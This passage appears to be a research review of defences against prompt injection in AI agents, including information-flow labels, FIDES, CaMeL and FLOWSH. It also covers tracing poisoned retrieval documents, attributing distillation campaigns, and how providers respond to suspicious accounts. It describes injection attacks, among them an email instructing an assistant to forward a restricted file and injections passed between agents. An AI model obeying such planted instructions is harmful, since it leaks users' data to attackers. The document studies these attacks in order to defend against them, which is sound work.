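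More intensive training has helped. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, trained GPT-5-Mini against a second model that kept inventing new attacks. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and robustness to human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model still failed against the human testers about one time in eight, which is high for an assistant that strangers can email as often as they like. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 71% of the time. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, cite a 2025 study in which attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the hierarchy combined with a similar defence.

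The training also makes it more important to label messages correctly. As *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains, any text with a privileged label has more influence on a model trained this way, even if the label was applied by mistake.

### Labels that travel with the data

The ranking of instructions resembles an older rule in computer security that a low-ranked source must not change anything above it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this rule "no write up." In traditional systems, software enforces such rules, so nobody has to trust a model to follow them. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) dates this approach, called information-flow control, to work from 1976 and describes how researchers have adapted it to AI agents.

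The software attaches a label to each piece of data, gives anything derived from that data a combined label, and checks the labels before any action that could do harm. Costa and colleagues, at Microsoft, built a system called FIDES that uses two labels. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. For a text made from x and y, the rules are:

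integrity = untrusted if x or y is untrusted, otherwise trusted

readers = readers of x ∩ readers of y

If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Kolluri and colleagues, who developed FIDES further, let an agent send data out if it decided to do so using only trusted information, or if every recipient may already read the data. Because either condition is enough, users can still choose to share their own secrets. For other sensitive actions, the agent must have decided to act using only trusted information.

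### An email that asks for a file

Suppose Lena asks her assistant what her latest email says. The email is from a stranger, Max, and contains an instruction to forward him a budget file that only Lena and her colleague Ben may read. The simplest design keeps one label for the whole conversation and updates it whenever the model reads something new.

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the conversation afterwards | Decision |
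|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lena asks about her latest email | Trusted; anyone may read | Trusted; anyone may read | No check needed |
| 2. The assistant opens the email | Untrusted; Lena and Max may read | Untrusted; Lena and Max may read | Allowed, because it only reads |
| 3. The model follows Max's instruction and opens the budget | Trusted; Lena and Ben may read | Untrusted; only Lena may read | Allowed, because it only reads |
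| 4. The model asks to send the budget to Max | No new data | Untrusted; only Lena may read | Refused |

The request in step 4 fails both conditions, because the conversation is untrusted and Max may not read the budget. The software refuses it without having to recognise the email as an attack, so Max can't avoid the refusal by wording his instruction differently. If Lena herself had asked the assistant, before it opened any email, to send Max the file, the software would have allowed it because the conversation would still have been trusted.

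This simple design also blocks harmless work. If Lena wants to send Ben a summary of the email, the software blocks it, because the conversation is untrusted after step 2 and Ben is not a permitted reader of the email. FIDES avoids this by storing the email's text in a variable and giving the model that plans the work only the variable's name. A second, "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the text and puts a summary in another variable. The planning model then issues a call to send that variable to Ben. Its decision is still trusted because Max's words were never in its input.

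Max can still interfere with the summary. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model return an empty summary. But Max can't add a recipient or attach the budget.

Sometimes the planning model needs a fact about the email, such as whether it contains a meeting request. FIDES can limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no and record this limit in the label. A rule may then allow the planning model to use the answer, since a single yes or no can't contain an instruction.

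CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the models in a similar way but makes the plan earlier. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planning model turns the user's request into a short program. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels and allows or denies the call. For Lena's summary, the program would open the email, summarise it and send the result to Ben, and Max's email couldn't add another step.

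CaMeL still needs labels because an attacker may be able to change a value that the plan uses. For instance, if Lena asked the assistant to send the budget to whatever address the email gave, Max could choose the recipient without changing the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) lists altered recipients and file names among the attacks that CaMeL's labels can block.

### What labels prevent and what they cost

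Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in which attackers can plant instructions in emails, files and web pages. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with the label checks turned off and none with them on. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted every type of field that the benchmark's attacks used. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't show how well a company would label its own data.

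The next table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss in three of the four settings. In the travel setting, the rules already allowed most actions, so FIDES gained little from its variables, and the model often used them incorrectly. Using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%.

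A better model can't recover all of the lost tasks. In 43.8% of the banking tasks, the agent has to read something before it can decide what to do. In some of these, the user tells the agent to open a file and follow the instructions inside, and the checks block the payment because the file is untrusted. The software can't distinguish a bill that the user wants to pay from an attacker's fake bill.

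*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo tasks as of mid-2025. Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to a rule that treats all untrusted input as equally risky. They propose allowing read-only actions after a basic check, asking for a quick confirmation before changes within the user's own files, and keeping the full checks for irreversible actions such as bank transfers.

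Newer models lose less performance under the restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. Adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### Asking the user less often

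The software can ask the user to approve an action instead of refusing it. But people who get many such requests stop reading them. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic report that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. Labels can reduce the number of requests by identifying the actions that don't need approval.

Kolluri and colleagues built an agent called PRUDENTIA that takes the labels and rules into account when it plans. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. Using o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of the AgentDojo tasks without any approval. FIDES completed 50.1%, and an ordinary agent that asked before every sensitive action completed 24.3%. But if a user vouches for a document without noticing a hidden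 instruction in it, the system treats that instruction as trusted too.

Kim and colleagues applied labels to the command line, where one short command can start several programs and change many files. Their system, FLOWSH, runs the command in an isolated area instead of trying to predict what it will do. It records which files and websites the command reads, and holds back any file change or network request that would break the rules. The user can then decide whether to allow the actual change, rather than having to judge a line of code.

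Compared with a permissive isolated environment that asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee safety, FLOWSH made 5.8 times fewer approval requests per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a command-line benchmark. Its task completion rate was also lower, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on the command-line benchmark. In a separate test without approvals, none of the attacks succeeded, even when the researchers assumed an attacker fully controlled the model's output after an injection.

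These designs all assume that the software handling the labels is sound. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) instead assumes that an attacker may control the software that runs the agent. The agent receives short summaries and reference numbers in place of sensitive data, and only a separate program can send anything out. That program checks that the request exactly matches the one approved under the rules, so changing the recipient afterwards invalidates the approval. With GPT-4o mini, the attack success rate on AgentDojo fell from 31.5% to 0.64%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

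### Trusted sites with untrusted comments

One label for a whole website is too coarse, because a reputable site may display comments from anyone. In tests on simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab, Kolluri and colleagues labelled users' posts as untrusted and the sites' own buttons and text boxes as trusted. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of tests, depending on the model and site, but never diverted PRUDENTIA. However, the tasks suited this approach, because an agent can upvote a post or add a comment without reading what other users have written.

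Agents that work from screenshots are harder to protect. A rule for sending email can refer to the recipient, but a click could do almost anything, depending on what is under the cursor. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare for many possible screens before it had any information about the real one. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Misleading content on a page could not add steps to the plan, but it could influence which of the prepared steps the agent took.

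### Summaries, memory and messages between agents

Traditional tracking software follows exact values through a computer's memory. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that an agent may summarise or translate what it reads, so an attacker's instruction can survive even if none of the original words do. To deal with this, FIDES treats everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted. This is safe, but one untrusted sentence can then restrict the rest of a long conversation. *Ghost in the Agent* proposes a tool that reconstructs the likely connections afterwards, which can help an auditor understand an incident but can't stop one in progress.

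Saving text can also separate it from its label. Suppose Lena's assistant saves a note about Max's email and opens it a month later. If the system trusts the assistant's own notes, it will now trust Max's words because they were saved in one. FLOWSH keeps each label with its file, so a later session that reads the file inherits the restrictions.

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. The second agent treats the first agent's message as its user's request, including any untrusted text inside it. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They tested teams of agents with 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately. Every successful attack against CaMeL worked because a label had disappeared between agents. None succeeded against a new version that sends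 instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached.

That improvement was small because few attacks had got past CaMeL. But the researchers also proved that the weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about what the agents can do, if a team of two or more receives any untrusted data, some user request will let that data change an agent's plan. Signing messages between agents wouldn't fix this, because a signature shows which agent sent a message but not where its content came from.

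### Tracing an incident back to a document

If an attack succeeds anyway, investigators can look for the text that caused it. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptLocate*, describe a method that starts with a document known to contain an injection:

1. It splits the document into segments that each make sense alone.
2. It identifies the segments that contain injected instructions.
3. It looks for segments with other material that the attacker added for those instructions to use.

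The researchers report that the method located injections accurately in tests with eight existing attacks and eight adapted to it. Someone who knows which segments are the attacker's can remove them and recover the rest of the document.

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection for texts related to a question and gives them to the model. An attacker can plant a false document in the collection to make the model answer a particular question wrongly, and often nobody knows which document to examine. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) was the first work on tracing such documents. It suggests a feedback button for users to report wrong answers, after which the system searches for the texts responsible.

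*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) describes RAGOrigin, a tracing system that first narrows the collection to a few dozen candidate texts. It then scores each candidate's responsibility and sets a threshold to separate poisoned texts from harmless ones. According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), tracing methods of this type evaluate a text by its search rank, its similarity in meaning to the question, and its effect on the answer.

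Narrowing the search also limits false positives. Suppose a tracer wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts. It would wrongly flag about 10,000 in a collection of a million, but fewer than one on average among 40 candidates.

A long document may be harmless except for one altered sentence. RAGCharacter, the method in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), looks for the exact characters responsible, so an editor could correct a company handbook without deleting it. The paper tests the method on two datasets with five families of attack and six models. RAGCharacter needs a complete log of the original run, so the system must have kept one before anyone knew that something was wrong.

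### From a document to its author

Finding the document responsible doesn't identify the person who wrote the harmful part. Costa and colleagues describe a more detailed integrity label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When the system combines two texts, it also combines their lists. If Ana, Ben and Carla can edit one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev can edit another, the label on a summary of both lists all four people. This gives an investigator a list of suspects, but the list grows as sources are added, and it includes everyone if one source is a page that anyone can edit.

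Even a document with one listed author may have come from someone else, such as an attacker who stole the author's password. A comment on a public site may be traceable only to a new account. To identify the attacker, investigators need evidence from outside the text, such as the site's login records.

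## How sure can investigators be about who was behind an attack?

Login records, payment cards and shared prompts can connect requests to accounts, and accounts to each other. Public accusations usually go further and name a company or a government. Each step beyond the accounts needs a different kind of evidence, so a provider may be almost certain which accounts took part in an attack but know little about who ordered it.

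### From a request to a government

The table sets out attribution as a ladder with five steps.

| Step | Question | Useful evidence | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request to account | Which account sent the request? | The provider's log of keys and logins | Someone stole the key, or nobody kept the log |
| Account to cluster | Which accounts work together? | Shared payments, addresses, timing and prompts | An employer or a relay connects unrelated people |
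| Cluster to operator | Which people run the accounts? | Personal logins, reused usernames, mistakes | False names, hired front persons |
| Operator to organisation | Whom do they work for? | Company networks, staff profiles, internal documents | They acted privately or for a contractor |
| Organisation to state | Did a government order, fund or know about the work? | Intercepted messages, contracts, informants | Shared interests look like instructions |

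Doubt accumulates with each step. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of the five steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, describe a similar loss of certainty in hacking investigations. They distinguish a technical level (how the intruder got in), an operational level (how the whole attack worked and what kind of attacker it suggests) and a strategic level (who was responsible, and why). Uncertainty tends to grow towards the strategic level, because a log can show how an intruder entered a network but rarely shows a motive. But investigators don't always start at the technical level. An intelligence agency may learn of an operation from an informant before anyone finds a technical trace. The agency's evidence about the sponsor then doesn't depend on every earlier step,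 so multiplying the five probabilities would give too low a figure.

How sure investigators can be depends heavily on the range of sources available to them. In 1998, investigators discovered intrusions at the US Defense Department, NASA and several universities. They started with data from the affected computers, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspected buildings, which they checked for newly installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that this wider evidence allowed the investigators to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

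An AI provider has no informants or overhead images, but its records may contain evidence of who was behind an attack that ordinary network logs lack, because attackers sometimes ask a chatbot to help with their own paperwork.

### An operation with no named sponsor

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts used to write comments and draw cartoons attacking US tariffs and technology policy. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and hid their location with VPNs. They often used terms typical of China's public security system, for instance when asking for assessments of the risks from protests and petitions. One user called their social media accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with comments.

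From this, OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably came from China and supported activities aligned with the interests of the Communist Party, but said it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation". The same evidence would fit police officers, a police contractor, or a company hoping to win a police contract.

OpenAI also judged the evidence insufficient to connect this operation to an earlier one. An account on X had posted images of the Philippine president that accounts in the earlier operation had also shared, but anyone can copy a public image. OpenAI made a more specific attribution in the report's other case, assessing that the operators probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients.

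Evidence can fit one suspect well without ruling out others. In an earlier case, OpenAI banned accounts whose Korean-speaking operators had used ChatGPT to develop malware. Their working hours matched time zones that include China and Korea, and their activity overlapped with a security firm's report on attacks against diplomatic missions in South Korea. This evidence was consistent with North Korean hackers, but the language and working hours would fit South Koreans equally well, and OpenAI said it could not independently attribute the activity to North Korea.

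### Why individuals matter

Soldiers wear uniforms and military aircraft carry markings, so a country can often identify an attacking army without identifying any of its members. Accounts have no such markings, and Rid and Buchanan explain that investigators may first have to find a person and then work out whom that person serves.

Rid and Buchanan's main example is a 2014 report by the security company CrowdStrike. A researcher noticed that one username kept appearing in coordinated intrusions and used registration data to connect it to a named man. The man's online photo albums showed military hats and an office that the researcher matched to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found the evidence convincing because several sources agreed. They also report that the leading security companies disagree about how useful it is to research individuals.

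Anthropic used a similar link in February 2026, when it matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Even a correct match doesn't show whether an employee was following instructions, working on a private project or trying out a competitor's product. In the Moonshot case, the scale makes the last two explanations less likely, since few people would send millions of requests for their own purposes.

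### OpenAI's July 2026 campaign

A provider's confidence can differ from one step to the next, as shown by a campaign to extract the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on July 1, 2026. On July 24 and 25, it observed 16,000 requests from about 4,000 users that matched the same extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

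Over the two days, users averaged only two requests each per day, too few for any sensible volume limit to catch. The number of accounts and the similarity of their requests were much more informative.

OpenAI is in a strong position to identify the accounts involved, the first step in attribution. The operators sent requests through the normal service, which should have recorded the account behind each one. OpenAI says they did not break into a database or gain direct access to stored conversations.

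The second step was harder. OpenAI said it was unclear whether all the activity was related, and it attributed only a "core cluster", not all 15,000 users, to individuals working on behalf of Moonshot. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, which suggests that different people could discover the method separately, so two accounts that used it did not necessarily have the same operator.

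The phrase "on behalf of" also leaves some uncertainty about the fourth step. It could cover employees, contractors or a data vendor that sells to Moonshot, and the company would have different degrees of control over each.

OpenAI published no technical evidence or reasoning for the attribution. It told Johnson that it was not sharing more "for security reasons". This is plausible, because the signals that exposed one group of accounts may also expose the next. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI relied on one clue or many. OpenAI did share information about the incident with groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, so other developers may be able to check some of its claims against their own records.

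Whether Moonshot used the material is a separate question. It released its Kimi K3 model on July 16, so the requests from the surge of July 24 and 25 can't have contributed to that release. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs.

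### Three clues or one?

Investigators can combine clues about an organisation in the same way as signals that link accounts. Suppose that 21 companies are equally plausible suspects in a distillation campaign. The odds that a particular one, company X, is responsible are then 1 to 20. The investigator finds three clues:

- The accounts are active during X's working hours, which is 5 times as likely if X is responsible as if another company is.
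- The billing addresses are in X's home city, which is 4 times as likely.
- The requests carry unusual software settings that investigators have seen in X's traffic before, which is 10 times as likely.

If the clues are independent, the investigator can multiply the odds by all three factors:

1/20 × 5 × 4 × 10 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 are a probability of 10/11, or about 91%.

Now suppose the investigator learns that all the accounts belong to one relay. The working hours are those of the relay's staff, the billing addresses are the relay's, and its software produces the unusual settings. X has used this relay before, so the relay's involvement still makes X more likely than other companies. But the investigator has really learned only one thing, that the requests came through this relay. If that is worth a factor of 10, the odds become

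1/20 × 10 = 1/2

This is a probability of about 33%. X would still be ten times as likely as any other single suspect, but an accusation against X would be wrong about two times in three.

Agreement between providers can mislead in the same way. If two providers suspect X because both received traffic from the same relay, the second provider's suspicion adds very little evidence. It adds much more if it has a different basis, such as an account that an employee of X opened directly.

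The numbers in such a calculation are judgements. If each of the three factors were half as large, the probability from the independent clues would be 56% instead of 91%. Rid and Buchanan argue that no formula can calculate or automate attribution, and warn that mathematical models can make it look more precise than the evidence supports. The calculation is still useful for checking whether an investigator has counted the same fact several times.

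### Planted clues and stolen keys

Investigators rely on clues such as working hours and language, but Rid and Buchanan point out that both are easy to fake. In 2014 the security company Kaspersky found Spanish slang and Spanish language settings in spying software whose servers were mostly in non-Spanish-speaking countries. The slang suggested native speakers, but a careful attacker could have added it to mislead investigators.

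A clue can be much weaker evidence if someone else might have planted it. Suppose X would leave the third clue above in 50% of its campaigns and other companies would leave it in 5% of theirs, which gives the factor of 10. If one in five of the other companies would plant it deliberately, the 5% rises to 24%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. The factor then falls to about 2, and the probability that X is responsible falls from 91% to 68%.

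Mistakes an attacker would have wanted to hide are usually better evidence. Rid and Buchanan describe how the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used years earlier in a request for technical help, which included an email address with his real name. They found that most of the convincing published evidence came from mistakes or from attackers who had not considered what traces their methods would leave. More sophisticated attackers leave fewer of these traces, so the cases in public reports probably make attribution look easier than it is.

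Even a genuine trace may lead to the wrong person. Rid and Buchanan distinguish between computers that an attacker has hijacked, rented or bought. A rented server may lead to registration records at the hosting company, while a hijacked one leads to an owner who knows nothing about the attack. Stolen keys and relay accounts cause the same problem for an AI provider, which needs to find out how the operator got access before it names the account holder as the attacker.

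Investigators can also mislead themselves. Rid and Buchanan warn that analysts at every level may produce the findings their superiors expect. A provider that has already blamed one laboratory for several campaigns may be too quick to blame it for the next. A second team could help catch this bias by reviewing the evidence without knowing the first team's conclusion.

### Records in different hands

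In their September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that Chinese AI companies spread their requests across several providers, platforms and routes so that no single company can detect the whole campaign. Some of the intermediaries automatically obscure information about their users.

One company may therefore have the requests, another the cloud account, and a third the real customer's name. The agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and intermediaries compare their records. This would help with legitimate intermediaries but probably not with relays.

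Governments can obtain some of the missing records by legal order or through intelligence work. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. The three agencies may therefore know more than any AI company, but outsiders have even less chance of inspecting their sources.

### The September advisory and China's reply

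In the advisory, the agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and list the American models that individual companies targeted.

The agencies are cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". A government can know about a campaign without ordering or paying for it, and by writing "likely" the agencies present even awareness as a judgement.

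Readers can check specific claims. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The dates may be loose, or the list may include later activity. The discrepancy doesn't refute the main accusation, but is a reason to ask how the agencies compiled the list.

China rejected the advisory the next day. A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the allegations had no factual or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, 2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused the United States of tying the interests of certain companies to national security. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies on these grounds.

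A foreign ministry spokesperson separately attributed China's progress to self-reliance. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* points out that she did not address the allegations against individual companies or the account of how they routed their requests. Because her denial was so general, it is no easier to check than an accusation without evidence.

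China's Ministry of Commerce made one factual argument in July, after a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. It said Chinese companies had released their models very close to the release dates of leading American ones. The timing does limit what could have happened. Anthropic released Fable in June and soon suspended it because of the US order, so the model had been available for about four weeks at most when Kimi K3 came out on July 16.

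But four weeks is long enough to collect a lot of material. Zhipu's campaign took only ten days, by Anthropic's account. The short interval makes it less plausible that Moonshot built the whole model around Fable's outputs, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot used them late in training.

*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a July reply from China's Ministry of Commerce, denies that Chinese companies distilled American models and argues that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to the research centre CSET, which translated it. The second claim has some support, since Asia Times reports that the American company Thinking Machines Lab used material from a Moonshot model in the early stages of refining its own model, Inkling. This is relevant to whether the United States applies a double standard, but it is not evidence of who sent the requests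 to Claude or ChatGPT.

### Accusers with something to gain

OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse. Chinese models that anyone can download have been undercutting American ones on price, and The Next Web observes that describing this advantage as the result of theft could influence buyers. The US government wants to keep its lead in AI, and the Chinese government wants to protect its companies from sanctions. OpenAI investigated the influence operation about tariffs, and it also linked the network behind that operation to false claims about OpenAI users' data.

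These interests make it more important for accusers to publish evidence that someone else can examine. The accusations can still be true, and the victim of an attack usually has the best records of it as well as a reason to complain. The recent accusations differ considerably in how much evidence they offer. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) covers the first accusation in the table.

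| Accuser | Party accused | Support that the accuser published |
|---|---|---|
| White House official, July 2026 | Moonshot | A statement that "we have information" |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People working on behalf of Moonshot, for a core cluster only | Dates and numbers of users and requests |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Numbers of accounts and requests, and the kinds of evidence behind the attributions |
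| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Six companies, with the Chinese government "likely" aware | Approximate dates and lists of the models targeted |

Readers can judge from Anthropic's description whether it used suitable kinds of evidence, but without the underlying data they can't tell how closely the metadata matched or how many innocent accounts would have matched equally well.

### Secrecy and publication

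Rid and Buchanan accept that publishing evidence can expose sources and methods, but they argue that officials tend to withhold too much. Published details make an accusation more credible, let other experts correct or extend it, and help other organisations defend themselves.

Rid and Buchanan compare two American statements. In October 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, discussed a destructive attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco and mentioned Iran a little later in the same speech, but gave no evidence of a connection. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and identified six victims, the stolen data and the times of the thefts. They think the second approach strengthened the government's credibility, even though the charges contained little forensic evidence. The security company Mandiant had published more technical detail about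 the same military unit 15 months earlier.

Publication can also disrupt an operation. After Mandiant's report, the activity it described stopped for 41 days and stayed below its usual level until almost 160 days after the report. Kaspersky's report on the Spanish-language software led the operators to shut down within an hour. But attackers learn from the mistakes that reports expose. An AI provider that revealed exactly which metadata had linked a group of accounts might not get the same evidence again.

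Some details become less sensitive once a campaign is over. OpenAI has banned the accounts from July and fixed the weakness they used, so it could probably say more about the size of the core cluster, or about how many independent kinds of evidence tied it to Moonshot, without revealing the signals. Rid and Buchanan also recommend wording that expresses degrees of probability, and a provider could state its confidence separately for each step of the ladder. For instance, it might be "almost certain" that one operator ran a group of accounts but consider it only "likely" that the operator worked for a particular company.

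### What outside verification would require

An independent reviewer could examine evidence that the provider can't publish, and publish only a conclusion and a level of confidence. The reviewer would first need a claim about specific accounts, dates and people. "Moonshot was behind the campaign" is too vague to test if the provider attributes only some of the accounts to Moonshot.

The reviewer would then need the original logs and some assurance that nobody had altered them or selected only the incriminating parts. Records of ordinary customers are just as important because they show how rare each shared feature is.

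A blind test would show how often the provider's method identifies the wrong party. The reviewer could mix the suspicious accounts with accounts whose operators are known, including customers of the same relays, and ask a separate team to attribute them all. If the team also blamed Moonshot for accounts that belonged to someone else, the original attribution would be much weaker. The provider would have to protect ordinary customers' data, for example by removing names and conversation text the team did not need.

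To identify who is behind a relay, the reviewer would also need records from other companies, such as the cloud platform or the payment firm. The accused company should have a chance to offer another explanation. It might show that a named person never worked there, or that a contractor used the accounts for another client.

A reviewer with complete access to a provider's records could establish only who sent the requests. To find out whether a laboratory trained a model on the answers, the reviewer would need the laboratory's training data, or a feature of the finished model that it could hardly have acquired any other way.

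## When should a provider act on a suspicion, and what do errors cost?

Providers usually have to respond to a suspicious account before they know who is behind it. They can look at the account more closely, call the police, or do something in between. A response needs more evidence if it would badly hurt an innocent user, or if that user would be unlikely to notice the mistake or get it corrected.

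### From a closer look to a call to the police

The table lists eight responses, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What a mistake does to an innocent user | Can the user notice? | Can the user appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching more closely | Staff may read private conversations | Rarely | Not without knowing about it |
| Slowing the account | Work takes longer, and software may fail | Yes, but it looks like a technical fault | Only if the provider explains it |
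| Asking for identification | The user hands over documents or loses access | Yes | Depends on the provider |
| Refusing some capabilities | Legitimate work stops | Usually | Sometimes, through a trusted access programme |
| Secretly worsening answers | The user relies on bad answers | Not if it works as intended | No |
| Banning | The user loses the account and anything built on it | Yes | Usually |
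| Telling other companies | The user may lose several services | Often only when another company refuses service | With difficulty, since each company has its own records |
| Telling the police | A visit, a search or an arrest | Once the police act | In court, after much of the harm |

A customer who is wrongly banned knows about the ban, and OpenAI promises in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) to review appeals. But if a provider wrongly suspects a customer and secretly gives them worse answers, the customer has no reason to complain, so the provider doesn't learn of its mistake.

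OpenAI has been adding measures less severe than a ban. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will share risky information more cautiously when a user's recent conversations contain warning signs. It will also be able to end a conversation when the user fixates on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such endings. If the system misjudged a crime novelist, the novelist would lose a conversation instead of an account. However, OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs, so the novelist might not know what to change.

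A provider that reports a suspected user to other companies can spread a mistake. De Mello Barreto favours a central reporting system because a banned user can move to another company's model. But if a second company bans someone only because the first one did, the first may take that ban as confirmation. Companies can reduce this risk by sharing the evidence along with the accusation, and by sending a correction when an appeal succeeds.

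### 900 right flags and 100,000 wrong ones

Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its monitor flags 90% of the malicious accounts and 0.1% of the others, which is 900 malicious accounts and 99,999 innocent ones. Because malicious accounts are so rare, fewer than 1 in 100 flags is correct. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban about 111 innocent customers for each malicious one.

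Now suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged accounts only. This check confirms 90% of the malicious accounts and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. The table shows the result and two variations.

| Checks | Malicious accounts still flagged | Innocent accounts still flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| With an independent second check | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
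| With a second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 810 | about 50,000 | 1.6% |
| With two further independent checks | 729 | about 10 | 99% |

Requiring several checks to agree reduces false alarms mainly when the checks make independent errors. If a classifier flags a novelist for writing murder scenes, a second language model that reads the same scenes may well make the same mistake. A check for payment links to banned accounts probably won't, because what the novelist writes doesn't affect which payment card they use. Each extra check also clears some attackers. The first monitor alone misses 100 of the 1,000 malicious accounts, but 271 are missed when all three checks must agree.

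Running an independent automated check before human review reduces the workload. If a person spent ten minutes on each of the first monitor's flags, the reviews would take about 16,800 hours, or a month's work for about 105 people. With the automated check first, the remaining 1,810 accounts would take two people about a month. Staff time is a constraint in practice. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing material.

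A simple rule connects these figures to the choice of response. A response is worthwhile if

P(flag is right) × harm prevented > P(flag is wrong) × harm to an innocent user

If only the first monitor has flagged a user, a response has to prevent more than 111 times as much harm as it would do to an innocent user. Running another automated check probably meets this threshold, but a ban probably doesn't. If the independent second check also flags the user, the required ratio falls to about 1.2.

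The rule gives less guidance when the possible harm is enormous, because almost any probability of a mass killing seems high enough to justify calling the police. But a police visit may not prevent the attack, and officers who receive a hundred false reports for every true one will probably stop treating them as urgent.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

OpenAI faced this kind of decision in June 2025, when its automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence, according to the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers considered whether the account had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it had not found "credible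 and imminent planning".

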